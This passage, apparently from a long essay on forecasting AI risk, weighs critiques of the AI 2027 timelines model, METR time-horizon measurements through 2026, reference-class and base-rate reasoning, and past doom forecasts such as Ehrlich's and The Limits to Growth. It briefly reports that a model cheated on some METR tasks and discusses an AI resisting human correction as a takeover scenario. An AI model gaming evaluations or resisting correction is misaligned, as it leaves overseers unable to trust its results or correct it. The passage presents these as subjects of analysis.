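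The forecasters' equation for the speed-up from AI research had a separate problem. When titotal ran it backwards, it implied that AI progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022. Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up progress on algorithms by only 3 to 30%. The equation also made the "exponential" option superexponential in practice.

### Six curves and a refusal

titotal then fitted two curves to METR's data, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the forecasters' superexponential formula. The other, which titotal named "quadexp", also speeds up, but gently. Over the existing data the two were almost indistinguishable. By 2030 the horizon is infinite on one and a few months on the other.

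To make the point more generally, titotal drew six curves and worked out when each would reach the two forecasters' thresholds.

| Curve | Assumption | Jurkovic's threshold | Lifland's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hyperexponential | Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027* | Jurkovic's median values, with AI research speed-ups | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| New normal | The fast pace of 2024–25 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
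| Quadexp | Progress speeds up gently | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| METR | The long-run exponential continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Last gasp | Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

Each curve fits the data if one accepts a plausible-sounding reason for giving some points less weight. Three of the six reach Jurkovic's threshold by mid-2027, but that doesn't mean the chance is 50%. titotal endorsed none of the curves and didn't think them equally likely, and, like the stories about the alien starship, they are only the ones somebody chose to draw.

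titotal wrote, "I am not going to propose an alternate model." The main reason was that any such model would probably be very shaky too. titotal was confident in some views about the future of AI, but found them hard to turn into forecasts for particular years, and thought that doing so would make people overconfident and leave them unprepared when something stranger happened. titotal instead advised making plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. Whether anyone can do that without probabilities is a question for later.

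### What the critique leaves open

titotal had shown that the model gave very little support to its dates. The result depended heavily on the shape of a curve that the data couldn't settle, and the forecasters had chosen that shape largely by intuition. Lifland later said as much about the 10% reduction, recalling in the interview that the figure had simply seemed "roughly reasonable". Anyone who had moved their credence in a superhuman coder by 2027 from 10% to 40% because of the simulation should have moved most of the way back.

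The objections are detailed, but almost all of them are undercutting, so they only return readers to the credence they would have had without the model and don't make 2027 improbable. Gregory Lewis was about right when he commented on titotal's post that the work shouldn't persuade anyone who didn't already believe in the scenario. titotal also claimed to be confident that AI couldn't cause an explosive acceleration through better software alone. That would rebut at least the later part of the scenario, but titotal gives no argument for it in the post.

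Lifland replied to titotal within hours. He accepted several of the criticisms, paid a $500 reward for them, and agreed that a graph the team had publicized didn't represent its model. He kept the main conclusion that a superhuman coder by 2027 was a serious possibility. He said that anyone who accepted his other modelling choices would still get a probability above 10% after removing the built-in superexponential growth. His updated models gave 25 to 40%. His reply is useful because it roughly estimates how much the objection matters, although the estimate relies on other parts of the model that titotal had also criticized.

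Lifland also called the forecast the "least bad" model available and challenged others to do better. That may be a reason to keep working on it, but a model can be the best in its field and still deserve little weight, as Stigler's 51% theory does. His other complaint was fairer. He noted that titotal never said how likely AI was to match people across the board by, say, 2030, and that it is hard to plan for extreme uncertainty without at least a vague idea of which outcomes are likelier. The critique therefore doesn't support the belief that early arrival is improbable.

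### Must time horizons become infinite?

In 2026 Lifland gave a more general argument for superexponential growth on the AXRP podcast. He expects that AI will one day be better than the best human at almost every task, however long. Its success rate would then be close to 100% at every task length, so it would have no finite 50% horizon. An exponential curve is finite on every date, so horizons can become infinite only if growth is at some stage faster than exponential.

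The argument is valid if AI will succeed almost every time at every length, but being better than people doesn't guarantee that. The interviewer, Daniel Filan, who was then working at METR, pointed out that METR's human times come only from people who succeeded. Suppose one person in 10,000 can do a certain task, and takes an hour. An AI that succeeds 30% of the time is vastly better at it than people are, but falls short of the 50% success rate that a one-hour horizon requires. If very long tasks are mostly like this, AI could beat people at every length and still have a finite horizon.

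Lifland prefers a different definition, which assumes that the person always finishes eventually and counts the AI as successful only if it works at least as efficiently as the person. With that definition, the horizon becomes infinite once AI is more efficient at everything. But METR doesn't measure quite that quantity, so the conclusion doesn't directly apply to METR's graph. A skeptic who believes that AI will level off below human ability on long projects can also reject the argument, because its premise is the opposite.

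A critic could grant all of this and still learn nothing about the date. Filan asked whether somebody with different intuitions could fit the past equally well and put the infinity in 2045 instead of 2027. Lifland called this an unavoidable problem for now. If each doubling takes 2% less time than the one before, instead of 10%, the formula for the time to infinity, T0 ÷ α, gives 225 months, or around the start of 2044 counting from spring 2025. Growing from 15 minutes to 16 hours takes 21 months on the 10% curve, 26 months on the 2% curve and 27 months on a plain exponential. For about the first 21 months, then, a forecaster would have to use differences of a few months to distinguish infinity in 2029, infinity in 2044 and no infinity at all.

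Lifland does expect a warning sign. As AI gets better at long projects, its success rate should fall less steeply from short tasks to long ones. He said this didn't seem to be happening yet.

### Which curves have the data ruled out?

For much of 2026 METR's tasks were too easy to settle the question. After a correction in early March, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. As quoted in Understanding AI, David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." By May METR was warning that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, only 5 of the 228 tasks took people that long.

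OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on some tasks, which made its time horizon even harder to estimate. Metavert reports that the estimate was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it left them out and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not endorse any of these figures.

In November 2026, METR published results from a set with much longer tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take people about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. These figures are consistent. Starting from GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, doubling at that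 rate for fifteen months gives 41 hours, whereas doubling every seven months would have given only 10.

titotal's curves use the 80% horizon, which is shorter. If the working week is a 50% horizon, and the ratio between GPT-5's two horizons still holds, the 80% horizon is now about 7 hours. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, gives an estimate of 26.7 hours for the best model in September, reconstructed from a general index of AI ability. The comparison below uses both figures.

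The hyperexponential and *AI 2027* curves can be ruled out, because both required at least 250 hours by the middle of 2026, about ten times the higher estimate. METR (2026) also provides evidence that doesn't depend on the graph. It tested Claude Mythos 5 in June and couldn't set an upper limit on its abilities, but judged it probably unable to fully and reliably automate advanced research projects lasting several weeks. These results rule out the curve drawn from Jurkovic's median values, but some of the simulation's many slower runs are still consistent with them.

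METR's long-run curve has turned out too slow. Doubling every seven months from 15 minutes in early 2025 gives less than 2 hours by September 2026. In January 2026 titotal said that METR's exponential had held up while *AI 2027*'s superexponential had not. Titotal was right about the shape, but the pace has been closer to the one METR saw in 2024 and 2025. ErnestScribbler found that the doubling time changes by less than 10% however one treats the uncertain human times, so measurement error is unlikely to explain the difference. Quadexp is probably too slow as well, since it gives roughly 2 or 3 hours for September.

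The last-gasp curve also fails, at least with its ceiling of 10 hours, which the higher estimate already exceeds. At 7 hours, a logistic curve with that ceiling would have lost 70% of its original growth rate and could not double again. METR has seen no such slowdown.

That leaves the new normal, an exponential at the faster pace, as the closest of the six. If the horizon doubled every 3.6 months from 26.7 hours in September, it would reach Jurkovic's 250 hours in about a year. If it started from 7 hours in November, it would get there in the middle of 2028.

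It is less certain that a superhuman coder would then exist. Naam compares METR's trend with the work that staff at OpenAI and Google give to AI. His ratios imply 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google, and he finds that OpenAI's grew much more slowly from June to October than the extrapolations predict. Staff may give harder jobs to better models, which would hold these figures down, but that is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a hundredfold. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports a similar weakness in METR's own tests. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. titotal had suggested in 2025 that a model might rise quickly on METR's scale and still lack something a good researcher needs.

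Other recent evidence favors the forecasters, whose assumption that AI would speed up AI research seems to be right. titotal objected that their equation for the speed-up didn't fit the past, and Lifland has since admitted that the equation was wrong because it ignored that discoveries get harder to find. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) summarizes METR's November study of Anthropic, which found capabilities advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks that AI's own contribution probably explains most of the increase. Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) calculates that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

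The data have therefore ruled out particular curves but not the general types they belong to. If the next doubling takes 3.6 months and each one after it takes 10% less time than the one before, the horizon becomes infinite in 36 months, near the end of 2029. If horizons instead have a ceiling of 400 hours, a model with a 40-hour horizon has reached a tenth of that ceiling, and METR's graph would be only 10% below the exponential today.

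## What can base rates say about an unprecedented catastrophe?

We can't yet tell from METR's graph whether AI progress is heading for a ceiling or an explosion. A critic may therefore prefer to ignore the graph and ask how often similar things have ended in disaster. This frequency, called a base rate, is an obvious source for the residual probability that anyone still needs after weakening a forecaster's argument. But an AI takeover has never happened, so someone has to decide which past events count as similar.

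### Forecasting from past cases

In the 1970s the psychologist Daniel Kahneman was working with a team on a school curriculum in decision-making. He asked everyone to write down how long it would take, and the guesses ranged from eighteen to thirty months. Then he asked the team's curriculum expert, whose own guess was in that range, how similar teams had done. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. Kahneman's team finished in eight years.

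Kahneman and Amos Tversky turned this lesson into a procedure now called reference-class forecasting. The forecaster chooses a reference class of similar past cases and finds out how their outcomes were distributed. They then start from the average of that distribution and adjust for the new case's special features, but only as far as such features have helped to predict outcomes before.

Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish specialist in large projects, made the procedure part of official planning. He and two colleagues compared the estimated and actual costs of 258 transport projects and found that railways cost on average 45% more than estimated, and roads 20% more. In 2004 he helped Britain's Department for Transport turn figures like these into standard additions to cost estimates. A railway planner who will accept a 50% chance of going over budget adds 40% to the estimate, and one who will accept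 only a 20% chance adds 57%. For a planned tram line in Edinburgh with a basic estimate of £255 million, these additions gave a budget of £357 million or £400 million.

The method suits railways because there are dozens of finished ones to count and "over budget" means the same thing for all of them. They also went over budget for similar reasons, since planners are optimistic and promoters want their projects to look cheap. Flyvbjerg found that the overruns had not shrunk in seventy years, so the next railway would probably resemble the earlier ones. A forecaster could therefore predict its overrun fairly well without knowing local details, such as the ground conditions in Edinburgh.

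### Which class does a case belong to?

Even good records can give different base rates for the same case, depending on which group is counted, a difficulty known as the reference class problem. Suppose a fifty-year-old man smokes and also runs marathons. An insurer's estimate of his chance of reaching eighty depends on whether it counts smokers, marathon runners or all men of fifty. A narrower class fits him better but contains fewer people, and the narrowest contains only him, so it has no record to use.

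In *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007), the philosopher Alan Hájek argues that the reference class problem arises for all the main accounts of probability, including those on which a probability is a degree of belief. People often treat it as a problem only for those who equate probability with frequency. An account can avoid the problem by putting hardly any constraints on what people believe, but then it no longer explains why anyone should let probabilities guide their decisions.

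Hájek thinks the man has no single real probability of reaching eighty, because every probability is relative to some condition. The man has one probability given that he smokes and another given that he runs, and the two don't conflict. Hájek concedes that this doesn't settle which probability should guide the insurer. By the same reasoning, a critic's claim that "the base rate is practically zero" is incomplete until the critic says what it is the base rate of.

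Choosing a reference class is less of a problem for an insurer with a million customers than for an insurer with one. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that making many predictions at once eases the problem, and that statistical methods can then resolve much of it. They don't think statistics can solve it for one individual, and humanity's first encounter with superhuman AI is a single case.

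### Inventions and successor species

In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander shows how the base rate can depend on which past cases we count. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since they began farming, and none of them killed everybody, so the base rate seems to be about 0%. But about a dozen times, a species has given rise to a more intelligent one, as when *Homo habilis* gave rise to *Homo erectus*. Each time, Alexander says, the new species wiped out the old one, so the base rate seems to be about 100%. Writers on the forum LessWrong call this kind of exchange "reference class tennis".

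Neither record justifies a flat 0% or 100%. Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession gives a more careful figure. If something has happened s times in n similar cases, then

probability that it happens next time = (s + 1) ÷ (n + 2)

For no disasters in 100 inventions, the rule gives 1 ÷ 102, or about 1%. That is small, but most people would not board a plane with a 1% chance of crashing. For twelve displacements out of twelve, it gives 13 ÷ 14, or about 93%.

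The rule assumes that every case had the same unknown chance of ending in disaster, and that every possible value of that chance was equally likely at the start. The second assumption is another use of the principle of indifference, which gave conflicting answers about the cube factory. A different standard starting assumption, due to the statistician Harold Jeffreys, gives about 0.5% for the next invention. The estimate also depends on how many past inventions people count as major. Laplace's rule gives 4.5% if there have been only 20, and 0.1% if there have been 1,000.

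The rule also implies that after 100 harmless inventions, there is about a 50% chance that at least one of the next 100 ends humanity. Few people who cite the harmless record would accept this, and those who reject it must have other reasons for thinking that inventions are safe. Presumably they know roughly how bicycles and refrigerators work and can see that neither could kill everyone. But then they are reasoning about how particular inventions work, and they need to do the same for AI.

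This is also why the assumption that the cases are alike is so doubtful. The refrigerator's safety record is very weak evidence about an invention that could in principle kill everyone. If only five of the hundred inventions had that potential, the relevant record is five cases without a disaster, and the rule gives 1 in 7, or 14%. Most of that 14% comes from the formula rather than the record, since the formula gives 50% with no cases at all, the same figure Alexander gave for "bloxors" being "greeblic".

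### What could justify choosing one class?

Sharing whatever produced the outcome is a better reason to put two cases in the same class than sharing a label. The harm from past inventions probably stayed limited because people could see it and then repair, restrict or abandon the inventions. People also build and sell AI, and can change it when it goes wrong. To the extent that this continues, AI belongs in the same class as those inventions.

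The argument for the other class is that humans dominate other animals largely because they are more intelligent, whereas technologies such as refrigerators have never been more intelligent than their owners. An AI system that pursued its own goals might prevent people from repairing or abandoning it. The choice of class therefore depends on whether people will still be able to correct AI systems more capable than themselves. Much of the disagreement between Christiano and his critics is about that question, so a base rate can't replace an argument about it.

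The successor class also has weaknesses. *Australopithecus* didn't design or test *Homo habilis*. Some ancestral populations may have changed gradually into their descendants, in which case their descendants didn't wipe them out. And species often die out without leaving more intelligent descendants, so the record doesn't isolate the effect of intelligence. We could instead count the species that have lived alongside a much more intelligent one. Rats have done very well alongside humans, and chimpanzees have survived so far, although we have destroyed much of their forest.

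Someone who can't decide between the classes could split their credence. Giving 90% to "AI will turn out like an invention" and 10% to "AI will turn out like a successor species" puts the total probability of catastrophe at about 10%. Nearly all of that comes from the 10% weight on the second class, which isn't based on any record of past cases. To get below 2% with these figures, a skeptic would have to defend being about 99% sure that inventions are the right comparison.

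Alexander concludes that thinking about AI in terms of base rates is just as hard as thinking about it in any other way. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor go further and argue that AI risk has no usable reference class. If they are right, neither critics nor forecasters can appeal to a base rate, whether low or high.

### What people mean by the "outside view"

Kahneman came to call a forecast based on a reference class the "outside view", and a planner's forecast based on the details of the case the "inside view". Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, once heard someone say that any attempt to understand AI's rapid rise to superhuman ability must use the outside view, because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was exactly backwards, since reference classes would be much more useful if such a rise had happened many times.

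Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo "Outside View"*, lists other things people call the outside view. They extrapolate trends, defer to surveys of experts, guess how much to adjust for a bias, or report an intuition as a "prior". Some just feel that a claim sounds too much like science fiction. He estimates that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class, and he complains that the rest get undeserved credit from the success of the original method. For example, the success of Flyvbjerg's railway figures is no reason to trust a feeling that AI takeover sounds weird.

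Kokotajlo recommends dropping the phrase "outside view" and naming the method instead. A reviewer of the post thought this went too far, because people also misuse words like "truth" and "entropy" without making them useless. The reviewer preferred asking speakers what they mean, which Kokotajlo called "very sensible". Either way, a critic who says the outside view is against Christiano should be able to name a reference class and say how many cases it contains. Kokotajlo's example of someone who could is the researcher Tom Davidson, who used four reference classes to estimate when transformative AI would arrive.

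### Doom has often been predicted

A popular reference class is earlier predictions of doom. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) lists nuclear war, pollution, resource exhaustion, overpopulation, global warming and, most recently, AI. Civilization has survived so far, and the magazine concludes that "the demand for techno-apocalypses is much greater than the supply."

The items on this list didn't all fail in the same way. A forecast of mass starvation by a certain year is wrong if the year passes and people have enough to eat. But a warning that a nuclear war could kill everyone remains untested because there hasn't been such a war. Other warnings may have led people to prevent the harm. The list also records what frightened people, which is only indirect evidence of what was dangerous. If the same kind of person keeps making the same kind of mistake, that is a reason to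 trust the next prediction less, though a weaker reason if that prediction rests on different evidence.

How much a false alarm should reduce trust in a forecaster depends on how likely the forecaster said the event was. *Against The Generalized Anti-Caution Argument* (Alexander, 2024) considers warnings that Russia might use a nuclear weapon if the United States gave Ukraine another type of arms. Ukraine received rocket launchers, then longer-range missiles, then fighter jets, and Russia used no nuclear weapon. Some commentators concluded that the warnings had been wrong. But suppose the people who gave them had meant that each new weapon carried a 2% risk, while their opponents put the risk at zero. Someone who began with even odds between the two views should still assign the first a probability of 48.5% after three deliveries with no nuclear attack.

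Each occasion that passes without a catastrophe multiplies the odds in favour of the forecaster's view by the probability the forecaster gave to nothing happening. The table shows how far a reader's credence in that view should fall if it starts at 50%, with the other 50% on a rival view that there is no risk.

| Risk the forecaster stated for each occasion | After 1 quiet occasion | After 3 | After 10 |
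|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 49.5% | 48.5% | 45% |
| 10% | 47% | 42% | 26% |
| 50% | 33% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 2% | below 0.001% | practically 0 |

Christiano put the risk of a takeover over the next twelve months at about 10%. A year without a takeover should only slightly favor the view of a skeptic who said 1%, because it multiplies the odds of Christiano's view relative to the skeptic's by 0.91.

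A date has much the same effect. Suppose one forecaster is 90% sure of a catastrophe next year, and another is 90% sure of one within the next twenty years, with the chance spread evenly over them. Again a reader starts undecided between each of them and someone who sees no risk. After one year without a catastrophe, the reader's credence in the first forecaster's view should fall to 9%. Credence in the second forecaster's view should be 49% after one such year, 35% after ten and 9% after twenty. If a forecaster says only that a catastrophe will come "one day", the passing years should neither lower nor raise the reader's trust. A forecaster who announces a new year whenever the old one passes has made several dated predictions, and readers should count every failure.

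Alexander's main example is a doctor whose patient wants to try an experimental drug. The doctor warns that 100 mg may not be safe, and the patient takes it without harm. The same thing happens at 250 mg and at 500 mg. The patient decides that the doctor is a fraud, takes 1,000 mg and dies. The doctor had said only that nobody knew whether the earlier doses were safe, not that they would be fatal. Every drug is toxic at some dose, so each increase raised the risk even as the doctor's warnings seemed to be wrong.

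Alexander contrasts the drug example with an imaginary Penny Panic, who announces before every election that the Republicans will rule as dictators if they win. Nothing guarantees that a party will eventually do this, or makes it more likely with each election, so her failed predictions should count against her as usual. He thinks AI is more like the drug, because it would be surprising if AI never became able to hack important systems or help terrorists.

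That is plausible, but it isn't enough to support a takeover forecast. Increasing the dose of a drug always ends in poisoning, but nobody has shown that increasing AI's capability always ends in a takeover. A skeptic can agree that AI will become dangerous at some level of capability and still think that people will keep control of it. That skeptic may reasonably treat repeated warnings of an imminent takeover more like Penny's than like the doctor's.

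Even complete distrust of the forecaster has a limited effect. In another of Alexander's examples, a pundit wrongly announces that Fidel Castro is about to die. People should then ignore the pundit and go back to the actuarial table for a man of Castro's age, rather than conclude that he will live forever. Similarly, a hundred discredited prophets of doom can at most return a critic to the probability of doom the critic would have assigned without them. But AI has no equivalent of the actuarial table, only the disputed reference classes.

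### Would anyone be left to record a failure?

Another objection to counting failed predictions of doom is that if a prediction of extinction had come true, nobody would be here to count it. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people are therefore bound to underestimate the risk, and that "for all we know, doomsday preachers may be great at their job." This objection applies only to disasters that would leave few or no survivors, which excludes most of Palladium's list. Famine and resource wars can destroy a civilization and still leave plenty of people to write about it, so their absence is ordinary evidence.

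The post draws on an argument about natural disasters in *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010). *Anthropic Shadow* uses its title term for the possible disasters that observers can't find in their own past because such disasters would have prevented them from existing. Suppose a gigantic volcanic eruption has a 50% chance of happening in any million years, and intelligent life has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 1,000 planets like Earth, 500 have an eruption, and 50 of those keep their inhabitants. Together with the 500 planets that had no eruption, that leaves 550 inhabited planets. Only 9% of them have an eruption in their past, although the true chance of an eruption is 5.5 times as high.

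The gap widens as the disaster becomes deadlier. If nobody can survive it, every observer will find no such disaster in the past, however likely it was. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that the past frequency of such a disaster cannot be trusted at all as a guide to its probability. If so, a hundred harmless inventions are no evidence about the chance that the next one will kill everyone.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts the arithmetic but rejects the conclusion. The calculation starts from a known chance of 50% and works out what survivors would see, whereas real survivors can see the record and want to know the chance.

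Suppose geologists find one eruption in eleven periods of a million years. If the chance of an eruption in each period were one half, the probability of exactly one eruption would be only about 0.5%, just as a fair coin rarely lands heads only once in eleven tosses. If the chance were one in eleven, the probability would be 39%. Life must also survive the eruption, but the probability of that is 10% in both cases, so the record is still 72 times as likely if the chance is one in eleven as if it is one half.

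Thomas explains this as two effects that cancel out. Given that life has survived, the record probably shows fewer eruptions than we would expect from their true chance. But survival is also evidence that eruptions are rare, and he thinks Ćirković and colleagues left this out.

We can sometimes learn from an observation that couldn't have gone otherwise, though this may seem odd. If Sarah fishes with a net that has six-inch holes and catches only long fish, she learns nothing from her catch about whether the pond contains short ones. In Thomas's variation, someone designed the net to catch every fish in that pond. The size of the holes is then excellent evidence that there are no short fish, even though Sarah could never have caught one. What she can infer depends on everything she knows, including why she has that net.

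He also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and would still be there if an eruption had destroyed all life on Earth. She can clearly treat Earth's long survival as evidence that it is fairly safe. Her contemporary Jack, on Earth, knows the same facts about the two planets. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and it is hard to see how either of them could learn anything about volcanoes from that.

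This doesn't quite end the dispute, because eruptions affect how many people ever exist, and philosophers disagree about whether we should match our credences to known chances in such cases. Thomas thinks we should, and points out that writers on the anthropic shadow hardly discuss the question. *Against Anthropic Shadow*, another forum post that opposes correcting for the effect, is labelled "Extremely uncertain".

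If Thomas is right, forecasters can't dismiss the record of harmless inventions on the ground that nobody would have survived a harmful one. The record is as strong evidence as it would be if Jill had compiled it. He also defends using a much longer record, the roughly 200,000 years that *Homo sapiens* has existed. That record supports a natural extinction risk of 1 in 100 million per year about a million times more strongly than a risk of 1 in 14,000. But the estimate applies to hazards such as asteroids and volcanoes, which have been around at a roughly constant rate for the whole period, while AI was absent for almost all of it.

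## Why did experts reject past warnings, and were they right?

A critic deciding how to object to a forecast can learn more from the reasons people gave at the time for rejecting past warnings than from a count of how many warnings failed. This section compares four well-documented warnings that experts attacked: Paul Ehrlich's forecast of mass famine, the computer model behind *The Limits to Growth*, Guy Callendar's claim that burning fossil fuel was warming the Earth, and two chemists' claim that the gas in spray cans would destroy ozone. Ehrlich's forecast was badly wrong, people still argue about *The Limits to Growth*, and the last two warnings were right, although hardly any of the numbers in any of the four were correct.

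### Famine and the price of metals

Ehrlich was a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies. His 1968 book *The Population Bomb* forecast that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s "in spite of any crash programs embarked upon now", and that nothing could prevent a substantial rise in the world's death rate. The historian Paul Sabin, in a story carried by the radio station WFDD, explains that Ehrlich and some other biologists extrapolated from animals, whose populations often grow until they run out of food and then crash.

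Famines in the 1970s, in Bangladesh and Cambodia among other places, killed millions of people but not the hundreds of millions Ehrlich had predicted, and the world's death rate fell. Ehrlich had also written that he had yet to meet anyone familiar with the situation who thought India would be self-sufficient in food by 1971. India's wheat harvest grew from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to about 20 million in 1970, largely because farmers planted new high-yielding varieties. Plant breeders had been developing these since the 1940s, so a critic in 1968 could have pointed to them as a specific reason for doubt. Ehrlich's defenders cannot say that his warning prevented the famine, because he had said it was too late for any programme to do so.

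His best-known opponent was the economist Julian Simon, who had himself worried about population growth in the 1960s. Simon came to think that scarcity corrects itself. When a material runs short, its price rises, and people then look for new deposits, use less of it or invent a substitute, until the price comes back down. This argument covers every raw material that people buy and sell, but it is more specific than generic skepticism because Simon named a mechanism and used it to forecast that raw materials would not become more expensive in the long run. The mechanism also has clear limits. Nobody pays a higher price for air as carbon dioxide builds up in it, so Simon's argument gives no reason to expect the atmosphere to correct itself.

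In 1980 Simon challenged Ehrlich to a bet. Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025) sets out the terms. Ehrlich and two colleagues chose five metals (chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten) and put $200 on each. Simon would pay the difference if the inflation-adjusted price of the $1,000 basket had risen by September 1990, and Ehrlich would pay it if the price had fallen. All five prices fell, and Ehrlich sent Simon $576.

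In *Luck or skill*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2010) worked out who would have won Simon and Ehrlich's bet, with the same five metals, in every ten-year period from 1900 to 2008. Ehrlich would have won 61 of the 99 bets, with an average return of 12.8%. Many people took Simon's win as proof that he was right about scarcity, but the period from 1980 to 1990 was among the 15 worst for Ehrlich. The one from 1998 to 2008 was his best. The 99 periods overlap heavily, however, so the data cover only about ten separate decades, and one long rise in prices can give Ehrlich several wins in a row. The average also makes his results look slightly better than they were, because a metal can't lose more than its whole price but can become many times more expensive.

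Our World in Data instead looked at each metal in each calendar decade and found that the two men would have split the bets about evenly. Over the whole century, prices hardly changed, although the world was producing 40 times as much copper a year as in 1900 and 250 times as much nickel. This long-run record is much better evidence for Simon's view than the bet itself. If prices fluctuate around a flat trend, Simon had only about an even chance of winning in any given decade. Suppose prices had an 80% chance of rising if Ehrlich was right. Then Simon's win had a probability of 50% under his own theory and 20% under Ehrlich's, so it should have raised the odds of Simon's theory over Ehrlich's by a factor of only 2.5.

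The bet was also a poor test of the famine forecast, because it covered metals such as tungsten rather than food. The two sides never agreed on a better one. Legal Planet's *Paul Ehrlich and the Bet* (2026) recounts that Ehrlich and the climatologist Stephen Schneider offered Simon a second wager on 15 trends that they expected to worsen between 1994 and 2004, including the amount of carbon dioxide in the air. Simon refused. According to Bet On It's *Truth Serum*, he wanted to bet on direct measures of human welfare, such as life expectancy and food prices, and he would have won. But carbon dioxide also rose, as Ehrlich and Schneider had expected. Each side had picked trends on which the other might well have agreed. They disagreed about whether the trends Ehrlich and Schneider chose would eventually reverse the gains in human welfare, which a ten-year bet couldn't settle.

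### *The Limits to Growth* and its critics

In 1970 the Club of Rome, an informal group concerned with global problems, invited the MIT engineer Jay Forrester to a meeting. According to Hayes (2012) in *Computation and the Human Predicament*, published in American Scientist, Forrester sketched a model of the world's economy and ecosystem on the flight home and had a working version within weeks. A team around Dennis and Donella Meadows built a larger model and published the results in 1972 as *The Limits to Growth*, which has sold 10 million copies.

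The model links population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources. In its "standard run", industry grows until the richest ores are gone. Mining then takes a growing share of the world's machinery and energy, leaving less to replace worn-out equipment. Industry shrinks, farms lose the fertilizer and fuel it supplied, and the death rate rises. The team concluded that if growth continued unchanged, the world would reach its limits within a hundred years, and that the most probable result was a sudden, uncontrollable decline in population and industry.

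Part of the argument is simple arithmetic. If a resource would last s years at today's rate of use, and use grows at a rate g each year, it lasts

years = ln(1 + g × s) ÷ g

In 1972, known copper reserves would have lasted 36 years at a constant rate of use, or 21 years with use growing at 4.6% a year. Even five times those reserves would have lasted only 48 years at that growth rate, so merely saying that there is more copper in the ground than people think doesn't answer the problem of exponential growth. A better answer is that reserves include only the copper that companies have found and can mine at a profit, and companies keep looking. The world has since mined more than twice the 1972 reserves, and reserves are now about three times as large as they were then.

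A group at the University of Sussex, led by Sam Cole and Christopher Freeman, published the most thorough critique, *Models of Doom*, in 1973. They disputed data and equations sector by sector, but their main objection was that the MIT team had tested technical improvements only as one-off gains. The MIT model still collapsed when the team cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, for example. If output doubles every 20 years, a fourfold improvement offsets only 40 years of growth. When the Sussex group assumed that technology would keep improving a little every year, the collapse was postponed indefinitely.

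A small change in the assumed rate of technical progress can determine whether a model predicts collapse. Suppose that the economy grows by 3% a year and the world has enough of some resource for 101 years at the current rate of use. If efficiency improves by 2% a year, use still grows by about 1% a year, and the resource runs out in about 70 years. If efficiency improves by 4% a year, use shrinks by about 1% a year, and all future use adds up to only about 100 years' worth at the current rate, so the resource never runs out. The two cases differ by two percentage points, and nobody in 1972 could predict the rate of technical progress that accurately. The MIT team replied in the same volume that improvements cost money and take time, and that their critics were relying on faith in technology.

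William Nordhaus, an economist at Yale, attacked Forrester's original model in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement Without Data", complaining that Forrester had not estimated the model's relationships from evidence. In the model, for example, a richer population grows faster if everything else stays the same, whereas population growth in real countries tends to slow as they become rich. Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), in *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had compared a single relationship, with everything else held fixed, to historical data in which everything else was changing too. That was a reasonable defence of the one equation, but it didn't supply the missing data. Allen (1975), in *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, a RAND Corporation critique, agreed that Forrester and Meadows had generally overstated the case for their model.

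In an interview with Willem Oltmans (1973), in *Seicho no genkai o meguru sekai chishikijin 71-nin no shogen*, a Japanese collection of conversations about the book, Nordhaus also credited Forrester's team with making explicit and quantitative what people had until then only felt as an impression. He thought this definiteness was what shocked everyone. It also made his own critique possible, because he couldn't have faulted the population equation if Forrester had only expressed a general unease about growth.

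None of these critics began with a complete rival forecast, though the Sussex group's altered runs came close to one. When the Meadows team later published a sequel, Nordhaus (1992) calculated that resource shortages and environmental damage would slow economic growth by roughly 0.3 percentage points a year until the middle of the twenty-first century, which would be costly but far from a collapse. He did take some environmental dangers seriously, and in the mid-1970s he became one of the first economists to study how to limit carbon dioxide.

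In this dispute, the forecasters appealed to nonlinearity. A defender of the model, writing for the website Resilience, says that economists tend to expect smooth and gradual change, while real systems "do what they damn please, including crashing down". If so, decades of steady growth are weak evidence either for or against a crash.

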